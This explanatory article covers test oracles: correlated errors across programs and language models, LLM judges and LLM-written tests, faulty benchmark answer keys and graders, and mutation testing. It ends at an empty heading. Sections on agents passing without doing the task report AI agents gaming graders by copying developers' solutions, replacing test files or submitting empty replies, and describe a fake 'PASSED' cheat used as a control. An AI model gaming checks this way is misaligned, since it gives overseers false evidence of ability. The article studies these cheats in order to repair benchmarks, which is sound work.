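Many engineers had long assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

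Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The paper's statistics imply that this would have happened on about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs would have checked each other much better than others. Version 20 failed on all 323 tests that version 8 failed, though the two were written at different universities. Comparing them could reveal those failures only on tests where they got different sets of the 241 results wrong. Version 22 was the least reliable program, with 9,656 failures, but version 3 failed on only 52 of those tests. Comparing these two would have revealed over 99 percent of version 22's failures, even though they failed together more often than chance would predict.

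Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry, which a clearer specification would not have fixed.

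Knight and Leveson cautioned that the programs were short and that one problem may not represent others. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they complained that supporters of multi-version programming had described the experiment inaccurately, and repeated that it had tested only whether failures are statistically independent.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

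Interest in the method faded partly because several versions of a program cost several times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap, so people are trying it again. Asking several models the same question is even easier. But these models learn from much of the same text, so they may learn many of the same mistakes.

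There is good evidence that different AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority often chose a different one.

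These figures show how often two wrong answers match, but not how often the second model is wrong when the first is (60 percent in the worked example). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common label among 100 human annotators.

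The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. In the worked example, this would make the second model wrong on 45 percent of the first one's errors. Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0 percent of the items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. In a simulation with independent errors, the majority was right about 94 percent of the time. All nine models gave the same label to 319 items, and 9 percent of those labels were wrong.

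Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But on the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the wrong labels were "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5 percent of all items. This looks more like a bias the models share.

### Does a different kind of model help?

Choosing a second model from another company may do little to prevent both models from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

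Reading the internal activity did not make the errors more independent either. Two models both accepted about 13 percent of false claims based on their yes-or-no outputs and about 9 percent based on probes, but nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy. On average, comparing two probes exposed only about 40 percent of the better one's errors, so the 60 percent in the worked example is plausible. However, these probes were wrong more often than the models in the example, so more of their errors would have overlapped by chance.

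A tester can prove some shared errors without labels. For example, exactly one of the claims "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false one. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those 10, the tester can detect those six shared errors from the contradictions. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so the tester can't prove a shared error from the verdicts alone.

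Some testers ask one model the same question many times and trust the answer it gives most often. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, warns that a model can repeat an answer because of a bias, a memorised shortcut or a preference for one position in a list of options. In one group of results on difficult science questions, the model gave highly consistent answers on 77 percent of the entries, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong.

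### How a judge model reaches a verdict

A second model can also grade the first one's answer instead of answering the question itself. Suppose the question is "Was 1900 a leap year, and why?" A tester can ask a judge model for a verdict in three common ways:

- Give it a rubric, or list of criteria, such as "says that 1900 was not a leap year" and "explains the rule for centuries". The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points and compares the total with a pass mark.
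- Give it a reference answer and ask whether the model's answer means the same. Unlike an exact text comparison, this allows for different wording. But if the reference answer is wrong, a judge that follows it will fail correct answers.
- Show it two answers and ask which is better. This is a pairwise comparison. It can rank two systems, but the better of two answers may still be wrong.

A tester can check a judge that compares pairs of answers by showing it the same pair in the opposite order. The judge should still prefer the same answer, so one that always prefers the first will fail. This check cannot detect a judge that consistently favours answers written in its own style, and Gorbett and colleagues cite evidence that judges do prefer their own outputs. Pairwise comparison also doesn't make a panel of judges more independent. In a pairwise task, Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.0 independent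 votes.

### One judge compared with two people

Mughal and Bilal used a language model to screen papers for their own review of test oracles, then measured how often it wrongly kept or wrongly rejected a paper. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the titles and abstracts of 2,245 papers and a written list of criteria. It kept 178 papers as possibly relevant and rejected the other 2,067. Two of the researchers then screened all 178 and a random sample of 207 rejected papers, without seeing the model's decisions or each other's.

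| | People kept the paper | People rejected the paper |
|---|---|---|
| **The model kept it** | 114 | 64 |
| **The model rejected it** | 1 | 206 |

The model matched the final human decision on 320 of the 385 papers, or 83 percent. The two people had agreed with each other on 90 percent. Nearly all the model's errors were keeping papers it should have rejected, because it was instructed to keep anything doubtful.

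The table suggests the model kept 114 of 115 relevant papers, or 99.1 percent. That figure is probably too high, because people checked every paper the model kept but only a tenth of those it rejected. They found one mistake among the 207 rejected papers they checked, which suggests about 10 in all 2,067. The model would then have kept 114 of 124 relevant papers, or 92 percent. A single mistake is weak evidence, and the researchers' own estimate allows for up to about 50 more relevant papers among those nobody checked.

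The same correction makes the estimated rate of the opposite error much lower. The model wrongly kept 64 of the 270 papers that people rejected, or 24 percent. If the sample was typical, people would have rejected about 2,120 of all the papers, and 64 is 3 percent of those.

Judging whether an abstract meets written criteria is easier than judging a long proof, so these rates may not hold for harder work. They can also change with the model being judged. The earlier grader missed a far larger share of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak one's.

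### Tests written by language models

A language model acting as a judge has to examine every new output. It can instead write a test once, which ordinary software can run as often as needed. In 65 of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, a language model wrote an oracle for something else to apply, and in 16 the model was the judge.

When a model writes a test, the hard part is getting the expected output right. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write complete tests from descriptions of programming tasks. In all seven collections of tasks, about 80 percent or more of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a bad input. Liang and colleagues also found that models often got expected outputs wrong. On the 114 contest problems, they considered only inputs for which three accepted programs gave the same answer. One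 model's expected outputs matched that answer 28 percent of the time, and a newer model's matched 50 percent.

Nexus is an attempt to fix this. Four copies of a model, each with different instructions, discuss the expected values. The model then writes its own version of the program, runs the tests on it and revises any that fail. With GPT-4.1-mini, 57.7 percent of the expected values were correct on one difficult collection, compared with 46.3 percent for an earlier method. The model writes its program from the task's documentation, although Huang and colleagues describe the program as a source of truth independent of that documentation. If the model misreads the task in the same way when choosing an expected value and when writing the program, the program will confirm the wrong value.

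When a model is given the code it has to test, its expected values may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, generated tests treated faulty behavior as correct more often than they revealed the fault. Such tests can accumulate as a project grows. The researchers combined faults from successive changes to SciPy in one copy of the code, and at the end generated tests still treated 20 of the 23 faults as correct behavior, on average. Across the three projects, the developers' own tests caught only 14 to 30 percent of the accumulated faults.

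Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, found a different pattern. They took 36 real bugs in Java programs, removed the assertions from tests that had revealed them, and asked two older models to write new ones. They gave the models the buggy code without mentioning the bug. When the models were given the whole class containing the code, 54 percent of their attempts correctly failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. Another 17 percent failed on both versions, so they would have raised a false alarm after the repair. By subtraction, fewer than 1 percent passed only on the buggy version.

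The instructions may explain much of the difference. Charoosaei and colleagues let the model revise a test until it passed, which rewards it for copying the program's behaviour. Bodicoat and colleagues did not allow such revisions. They also used inputs already known to trigger the bug, so their model had fewer ways to miss it.

A developer can keep a model from copying the code by not showing it the code. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models a requirement in plain language and little else. They compared the resulting oracles with the program and with an oracle they had written themselves from the requirement. Four of the five models matched the requirement 2 to 3 percentage points more often than they matched the program. The best model matched the requirement 89 percent of the time.

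This is encouraging, but the study covered only ten bugs from one project. The requirement and the program gave the same answer in 96 percent of the cases, so few cases could show a difference. The researchers also wrote each requirement after seeing how programmers had repaired the bug, so they knew which behaviour mattered. A customer writing a requirement before the program exists would not know that.

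### Where does an oracle's authority come from?

Mughal and Bilal classify oracles by the evidence someone could cite to defend a verdict. They distinguish seven sources of authority and assign each of their 83 studies a main one. They classify oracles this way because identical assertions can have different sources. For example, an assertion that `isLeapYear(1900)` must return false could come from the calendar rule, the present code or a language model's memory, and a programmer who disputed it would have to look for the evidence in a different place in each case.

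| Source of authority | Evidence for the verdict on 1900 | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | The written leap-year rule | 35 |
| The current implementation | What the present code or its existing tests say | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | Nothing outside the model | 17 |
| Human criteria | What a person asked for in this particular case | 7 |
| A separate implementation | The result of another program | 5 |
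| An earlier version | The result before the latest change | 2 |
| Implicit signs of failure | Whether the program crashed | 0 |

"LLM-as-a-judge" is not in the table because it describes how someone obtains a verdict. A judge relies on a specification if it has the leap-year rule in its instructions or looks the rule up online. Otherwise, it relies on its own knowledge.

Evidence within one row can still vary in strength. A program that another team wrote from scratch is a better check than several programs from one language model, even if they all agree. Mughal and Bilal stress that their ranking of sources rests on argument, not on measured error rates. A careful separate program can be more reliable than a bad specification.

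Researchers could measure the reliability of these oracles more directly than they usually do. In 52 of the 83 studies, they compared the model's oracle with one they already considered correct, but they put faults into a program to see whether the oracle caught them in only 13. They reported assertions that were missing or too weak, which can miss faults, in 38 studies, and assertions that were too strict in 11.

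### What a judge is good for

Judges can grade far more outputs than people can. In Mughal and Bilal's review, the model saved the researchers from screening 1,860 papers. Developers rely on judges for the same reason when they compare chatbots, assign rewards to models during training and run safety tests.

A judge can be useful even if it shares many errors with the model it checks. In the worked example with shared errors, the two models disagree on 80 questions, and the first model is wrong on 40 of them. Someone who reviewed 80 questions at random would find only about eight of its errors. A tester can therefore find faults faster by reviewing the disagreements first.

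The 920 agreed answers contain the other 60 errors. A random sample of 200 would include about 13 of them, enough to show that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. Gorbett and colleagues improved on random sampling by training a classifier to rank claims that two models had both accepted, according to how likely each claim was to be false. Depending on the data, 31 to 48 percent of the top-ranked tenth were false, compared with 5 to 18 percent of a random selection. But the classifier needed labelled examples and worked less well on new kinds of data.

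A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Kohli's nine models were right 67.5 percent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time. The best model did almost as well alone, but a tester needs reference answers to find out which model is best. Without them, a small panel is a reasonable precaution against choosing a bad judge.

A tester can also give the judge information that the first model didn't have, such as the written rule, a checked reference answer or the actual state of a database. Without the rule, two models that both treat 1900 as a leap year will agree on the wrong answer. A judge given the rule only has to apply it correctly.

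## How often are the answer keys and graders of AI benchmarks wrong?

Grading code can have bugs, and a judge model that follows a wrong answer key gives wrong verdicts. If the key for "Was 1900 a leap year?" lists "yes", the correct answer "no" is marked wrong, which is a false alarm, and the incorrect answer "yes" is marked right, which is a missed fault.

Which error is more common depends on the kind of question. A model seldom happens to give the same wrong number as a faulty key, so wrong keys to numerical questions mostly cause false alarms. On multiple-choice questions, a model's wrong answer is much more likely to match a faulty key, especially as different models tend to choose the same wrong option.

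### Wrong labels and wrong reference answers

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller described the problem of wrong answer keys in a 2021 paper, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Language-model benchmarks have this problem too. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), one of the best known, is a collection of expert-level academic questions. In 2025, Skarlinski and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30 percent of its chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

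In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks, with each physicist checking questions from their own subfield. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists checked only the questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They decided whether the fault lay with the question or its reference answer, with the grader, or with the model.

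| Benchmark | Questions | Failed every time | Faulty question or key | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HLE-Physics** | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| **PHYBench** | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| **PRISM-Physics** | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| **UGPhysics** | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model caused 12 of the 250 failures, about 5 percent. Most of the grader errors came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which compare formulas by fixed rules. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the answer key gave (√6/18)P. These expressions are equal, but the grader gave no credit.

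Many of the faulty questions left out information needed to answer them. A question in CritPt, another of the six benchmarks, asks for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two common conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. Such a question has no single right answer, so a failure on it isn't quite a false alarm.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent, even though its average number of correct answers fell from about 96 out of 202 to about 91 out of 116. The score rose because the auditors had removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in an earlier run. They were right to remove questions that nobody could fairly answer, but they did not check the 104 questions that the model had passed at least once. Some of those may be just as faulty, so 78.7 percent may be too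 high.

CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the theory of solids and similar materials, gives a better estimate because physicists reviewed every question, whether or not the model had passed it. They found 30 of the 50 faulty, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent after these changes, with the same grader used both times.

### When the experts corrected their own solutions

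*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions, from theoretical physicists. The problems require numerical answers that are hard to guess, to avoid relying on a judge model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several problems wrong, but when the researchers consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

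The experts had reason to recheck a solution only when Astra disagreed with it, so any mistake they shared with Astra would have stayed hidden. A shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is a number that is hard to guess, but some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so one could still have occurred.

Both the problems and the solutions had flaws. After the final runs, an automated analysis showed that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so Chandra and colleagues accept answers that follow from any convention the models chose. They warn that other ambiguities may remain.

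### How SWE-bench grades code

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark of 2,294 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have already resolved. Their solution, called the gold patch, came with tests, and the benchmark uses those tests as its oracle:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair, but not the tests. It writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
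2. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the developers' repair and passed after it, so these tests should show whether the agent has resolved the issue. The second group passed both before and after, so these should show whether the agent has broken anything else.
3. A program reads the results from the test log. The patch passes only if every test in both groups passes.

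The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests may reject a correct patch that solves the problem differently, or accept a wrong one. Suppose the issue is that `isLeapYear` returns true for 1900, and the only new test checks that year. A patch that returns false for every century year would pass, although it is wrong for 2000.

### Right solutions that fail

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an early attempt to remove unfair tasks, in which 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers for each. They flagged 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. The true error rate is probably lower, because one developer's objection was enough to flag a task. In one task, the tests required a warning to use the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

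OpenAI kept 500 tasks that had drawn no serious objections and called them SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2 percent on these tasks and 16 percent on the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks (27.6 percent of the benchmark's 500) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent of the 138, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions.

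In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that did not matter. For example, the tests for one task from the project pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for something not requested in the description. The description of one task from the mathematics library SymPy covers one problem with a function, but the tests check three because the original developers had fixed all three at once.

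The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated a much lower error rate of about 6 percent for the whole benchmark. It had checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and found 14 invalid. OpenAI's selection also included tasks that a model sometimes solved, and its reviewers may have been stricter.

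### Wrong solutions that pass

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite error among patches that had passed SWE-bench. GPT-4o wrote additional tests for each task, and the researchers ran them on both the agent's patch and the gold patch, which served as a pseudo-oracle. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the tests and patches by hand.

One task is to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data. In the original test, values are missing from both x and y. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists differed in length. The patch passed the original test, but an additional test with a value missing only from x triggered the error.

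The grader also had bugs. The program that reads the test log could not handle entries that ran over two lines, and in one case it misread the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Because of such bugs, the benchmark's lists of required tests contained errors for more than half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

With the extra tests and a corrected log reader, Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches that had passed, 169 on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on the smaller SWE-bench Lite. On the 26 Verified tasks whose tests they had found too weak, 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.7 percent) were wrong. The share for the whole benchmark must be lower, since they chose those tasks for their weak tests. For example, the leading agent on SWE-bench Verified had 275 passing patches, and at least seven (2.5 percent) were wrong. There may be more, because the extra tests can miss faults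 too.

### Auditing only the failures or only the passes

Auditors have to check failures to find false alarms and passes to find missed faults.

Even for the kind of error they can find, the share they report differs from the oracle's error rate. The earlier example of 10,000 tests had 490 failures, including 190 false alarms, and 9,510 passes, including 200 missed faults. An auditor who checked all the failures would find 39 percent of them mistaken, although the oracle fails 2 percent of right outputs. An auditor who checked all the passes would find 2.1 percent of them mistaken, although the oracle passes 40 percent of wrong outputs. To calculate the false-alarm rate, an auditor needs the total number of right outputs, and most of those are among the passes.

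Nobody can combine the two audits of SWE-bench Verified into an overall error rate, because OpenAI started with tasks that a model often failed, while Yu and colleagues started with patches that had passed.

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark that grades code in the same way. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the reasons. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed these, a researcher made the final decisions, and 200 were classed as broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Human engineers, five for each task, classed 249 as broken (34.1 percent).

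This audit covered errors in both directions. The engineers judged overly lenient tests to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI review put the figure at 4.1 percent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so more tasks may be broken.

The share of broken tasks also differs from the share of wrong verdicts, since a test that is too strict may fail one correct patch and pass another. A company called Datacurve tried to measure the verdicts directly, VentureBeat reports. It drew 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro at random, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a judge model to decide whether each patch worked. The benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5 percent of the time and rejected correct ones 24 percent of the time.

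Because Datacurve included both passes and failures, its method can estimate both error rates. The estimates are less certain because the sample has only thirty tasks, the judge model makes mistakes, and Datacurve produces a competing benchmark, for which it reported error rates of 0.3 and 1.1 percent.

### Agents that pass without doing the task

Zhu and colleagues, who showed that an agent could score 38 percent on airline tasks with empty replies, examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them checked results. In WebArena, where agents use websites, the judge model also accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A".

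Some of the flaws raised scores and others lowered them. KernelBench tests programs for graphics processors on random numbers that it always arranges in the same way, so programs that fail with other arrangements can pass. This inflated the measured share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks involving the Chrome browser had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

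Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could get 100 percent on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, by replacing the test files, though this does not show that any agent had done so. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) studied what agents did in 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They used judge models to check the record of each attempt for "unearned" passes, in which the agent had not shown the ability that the task was meant to test. Some of these agents had deliberately taken a shortcut, most often by finding the original developers' solution in the project's history. Others had submitted incomplete or unsupported work that the grader failed to reject.

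By the paper's counts, about 9 percent of the tasks that models passed involved an unearned pass. The share was 38 percent for SWE-Bench Pro and 5 percent for the other four benchmarks together. To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts themselves. They disagreed on eight, and the judges matched their verdict on all of the other 31.

An unearned pass can go to correct code, as when an agent copies the developers' working solution. The tests are then right to accept the code, but it is a mistake to conclude that the agent could have solved the problem by itself. Tests that examine only the finished code can't detect whether it was copied. Luo and colleagues looked only at passes, so their study doesn't measure how often these benchmarks reject good work.

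### Why defects appear as systems improve

A benchmark can be in use for years before anybody notices that part of its answer key is wrong. While models are weak, most of their failures are real, and the few false alarms are hard to find among them. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5 percent of right answers and correctly fails every wrong one. If a model is right with probability p, the share of its failures that are false alarms is

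0.05p / (0.05p + 1 − p)

With the same grader, the share of recorded failures that are the benchmark's fault is 5 percent for a model that is right half the time, 31 percent for one that is right 90 percent of the time, and 83 percent for one that is right 99 percent of the time. Someone who investigates a failure of the best model will therefore usually find a fault in the benchmark. The physicists who audited GPT-5.6-Sol's failures were in this position.

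False alarms also limit how high a score can go. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and the best model had already reached 80.9. But some models did pass such tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the project's release notes. As scores approach the limit, further gains can therefore come more from remembering the answers than from programming better.

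Better models also help people find the flaws. OpenAI notes that models can now inspect tests, patches and records of attempts at a depth that used to cost too much. But more capable agents can exploit weaknesses that earlier ones never found. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that all the compared Anthropic models passed, deliberate shortcuts rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1. The models did not all run under the same conditions, so some may have had easier access to the solutions.

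### When errors change the ranking

Grading errors can make every score wrong and still leave the models in the right order. With a again as the false-alarm rate and b as the share of wrong outputs that pass, the earlier formula for the pass rate can be rearranged as

b + (1 − a − b)p

As long as a and b are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, a better model still gets a higher expected score, but the gap between models is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With Datacurve's estimates for SWE-Bench Pro, that factor is 0.675, so a true lead of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.75, which chance could more easily reverse.

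Errors can also change the order of a leaderboard if they affect some models more than others. When Yu and colleagues corrected the SWE-bench results, 18 of 44 positions changed on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on the Verified one. Most of the agents that moved on the Lite leaderboard did so by only a place or two. At the top of the Verified leaderboard, Amazon's agent had led the agent devlo by 275 passes to 271. Seven of Amazon's passes and three of devlo's were wrong, so both ended with 268.

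Larger grading errors can hide much larger differences between models. On a sample of 70 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Claude Fable 5 passed 52 and the newer Fable 5.1 passed only 36. Luo and colleagues classed 39 of Fable 5's passes and four of Fable 5.1's as unearned, which leaves 13 legitimate passes for Fable 5 and 32 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 might have been able to solve some of the 39 tasks legitimately, so the 13 may understate its ability.

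False alarms can have the same effect. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led GPT-5.6-Sol by 46.5 to 26.5 percent. After Ansari and colleagues replaced the grader and removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol led by 90.2 to 89.9 percent, a difference of one attempt in 348. This new lead means little, because they had chosen which questions to review by looking at GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, which gave that model an advantage. But the correction shows that Gemini's original 20-point lead was not evidence that it was better at physics.

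## How can the tests themselves be tested?

Auditors of SWE-bench and the physics benchmarks started from AI systems' answers and had to work out whether each one was right. A tester can avoid much of that work by running the tests on a program already known to be right or wrong. If the tests reject a right program or accept a wrong one, the tests are faulty.

### Control solutions

A test suite can be checked by running it on control solutions, which are programs already known to be correct or incorrect. Suppose a suite for `isLeapYear` expects true for 2024 and false for 1900. A correct program should pass the suite, and an empty program that returns nothing should fail it. An empty control would have exposed the flaw in the airline benchmark, on which an agent that sent only empty replies scored 38 percent.

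In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe how they repaired the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. For every task they kept, they required that the original developers' solution pass the tests and that an empty patch fail them. In one task, wrong line endings in a data file had been making the developers' solution fail.

A control can also imitate a cheat. The same researchers wrote a script that leaves the source code unchanged but replaces the machine's Python program with one that prints "PASSED". The old grader gave it full marks because it ran the tests on the machine the agent had just used. The new grader copies the agent's patch to a clean machine and runs the tests there.

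Controls take only a few runs per task and need no human judgement if a correct solution is already available. But they reveal little about how the tests judge other solutions. SWE-bench's main tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the developers' repair, so they passed both controls by design. Many of them still rejected correct patches or accepted wrong ones.

### Seeded faults

A more demanding control is a program that is almost right. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The copies are called mutants. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant, and otherwise it survives. Here is a mutant of `isLeapYear` that survives:

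```
original:  return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
mutant:    return y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0
test:      assert isLeapYear(2024) and not isLeapYear(1900)
```

The mutant lacks the rule about years divisible by 400, so it gives the wrong result for 2000. The test doesn't include that year. Adding `isLeapYear(2000)` to the test kills the mutant.

This mutant survived because the test lacked an input. A mutant can also survive because the oracle is too weak, as in the earlier `getMax` example.

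The usual summary is the mutation score, which Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, define as

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant differs from the original in its text but behaves identically on every input. For example, `getMax` returns a if a ≥ b and b otherwise. Changing ≥ to > affects which value is returned only when a equals b, and the two values are then the same, so no test can kill this mutant. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 72, the mutation score is 72/90, or 80 percent. A tester who fails to exclude the 10 would report 72 percent and could waste hours trying to write tests that kill them.

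No program can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent to the original program. Shu and colleagues cite estimates that 4 to 39 percent of mutants are equivalent, but add that companies using mutation testing have had bigger problems with running costs and with fitting it into their work.

Testers can seed faults in answers as well as programs. To check a judge model, a tester could take a correct explanation of why 1900 was not a leap year, change the reason to the false claim that 1900 is not divisible by 4, and see whether the judge still approves it. Researchers also make mutants of neural networks, mostly to measure how much a test set covers.

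A high mutation score means the tests catch the kinds of fault someone thought to seed. Most tools make small changes, such as replacing == with !=, whereas a programmer may have forgotten a whole requirement. The score also doesn't measure false alarms. A test that failed every program would kill every mutant, so the original program must first pass the tests.

### Searching for both kinds of error

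Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *OASIs*, present a tool that looks for false alarms as well as missed faults. It examines assertions inside Java programs, and works with a person who knows what the program should do:

1. The tool searches for an input that makes the assertion fail. In one example, a program subtracts y from x, and its assertion requires the result to differ from x. The tool finds the inputs 1057 and 0. The result, 1057, is right, so the assertion has raised a false alarm.
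2. If the tool finds no such input within a time limit, normally a minute, it seeds faults. It looks for a mutant that changes a value the assertion could have checked but leaves the assertion's verdict unchanged. An equivalent mutant changes no such value, so the tool ignores it.
3. The person corrects the assertion, and the tool starts again. They stop when it finds nothing more.

A person is needed at the last step because, when an assertion fails, the assertion may be right and the program wrong. The researchers found four real bugs in a widely used mathematics library during their experiments.

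The improved assertions raised the mutation score, the share of seeded faults caught, by 48.6 percentage points on average, from about half to nearly all. Programs that started with no assertions gained 86 points, and those with handwritten ones gained 20. These figures probably overstate the benefit for real faults, because the score counts seeded faults, which are what the tool searches for. The person in the loop was also the paper's first author, who knew the tool well.

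In a later study, Jahangirova and colleagues first asked 33 master's students and six professional developers to judge assertions without the tool. For each assertion, participants chose "false positive", "false negative", "neither" or "don't know". They were right in 67 of 234 cases, or 29 percent. Leaving out the "don't know" answers raises this to 37 percent, hardly better than the 33 percent expected from choosing among the other three options at random. The professionals were right in 47 percent of cases and the students in 25 percent. The most common mistake was judging a weak assertion to be sound.

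The researchers then gave 29 other people two faulty assertions to repair and told them which kind of error each one had. Participants made 20 of 30 assertions fully correct with the tool, compared with 6 of 28 without it. Each repair with the tool took about four rounds, with a little over three minutes of human work per round.

This comparison somewhat favours the tool. An assertion counted as "fully correct" if it caught all its seeded faults and raised no false alarm, and only people with the tool could see whether theirs did. The others had to decide for themselves when to stop. The study also shows why a tester needs to search for both missed faults and false alarms. While strengthening the weaker assertion, nine of the 15 people with the tool introduced a false alarm at some point, and three still had one at the end.

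### Plausible wrong patches

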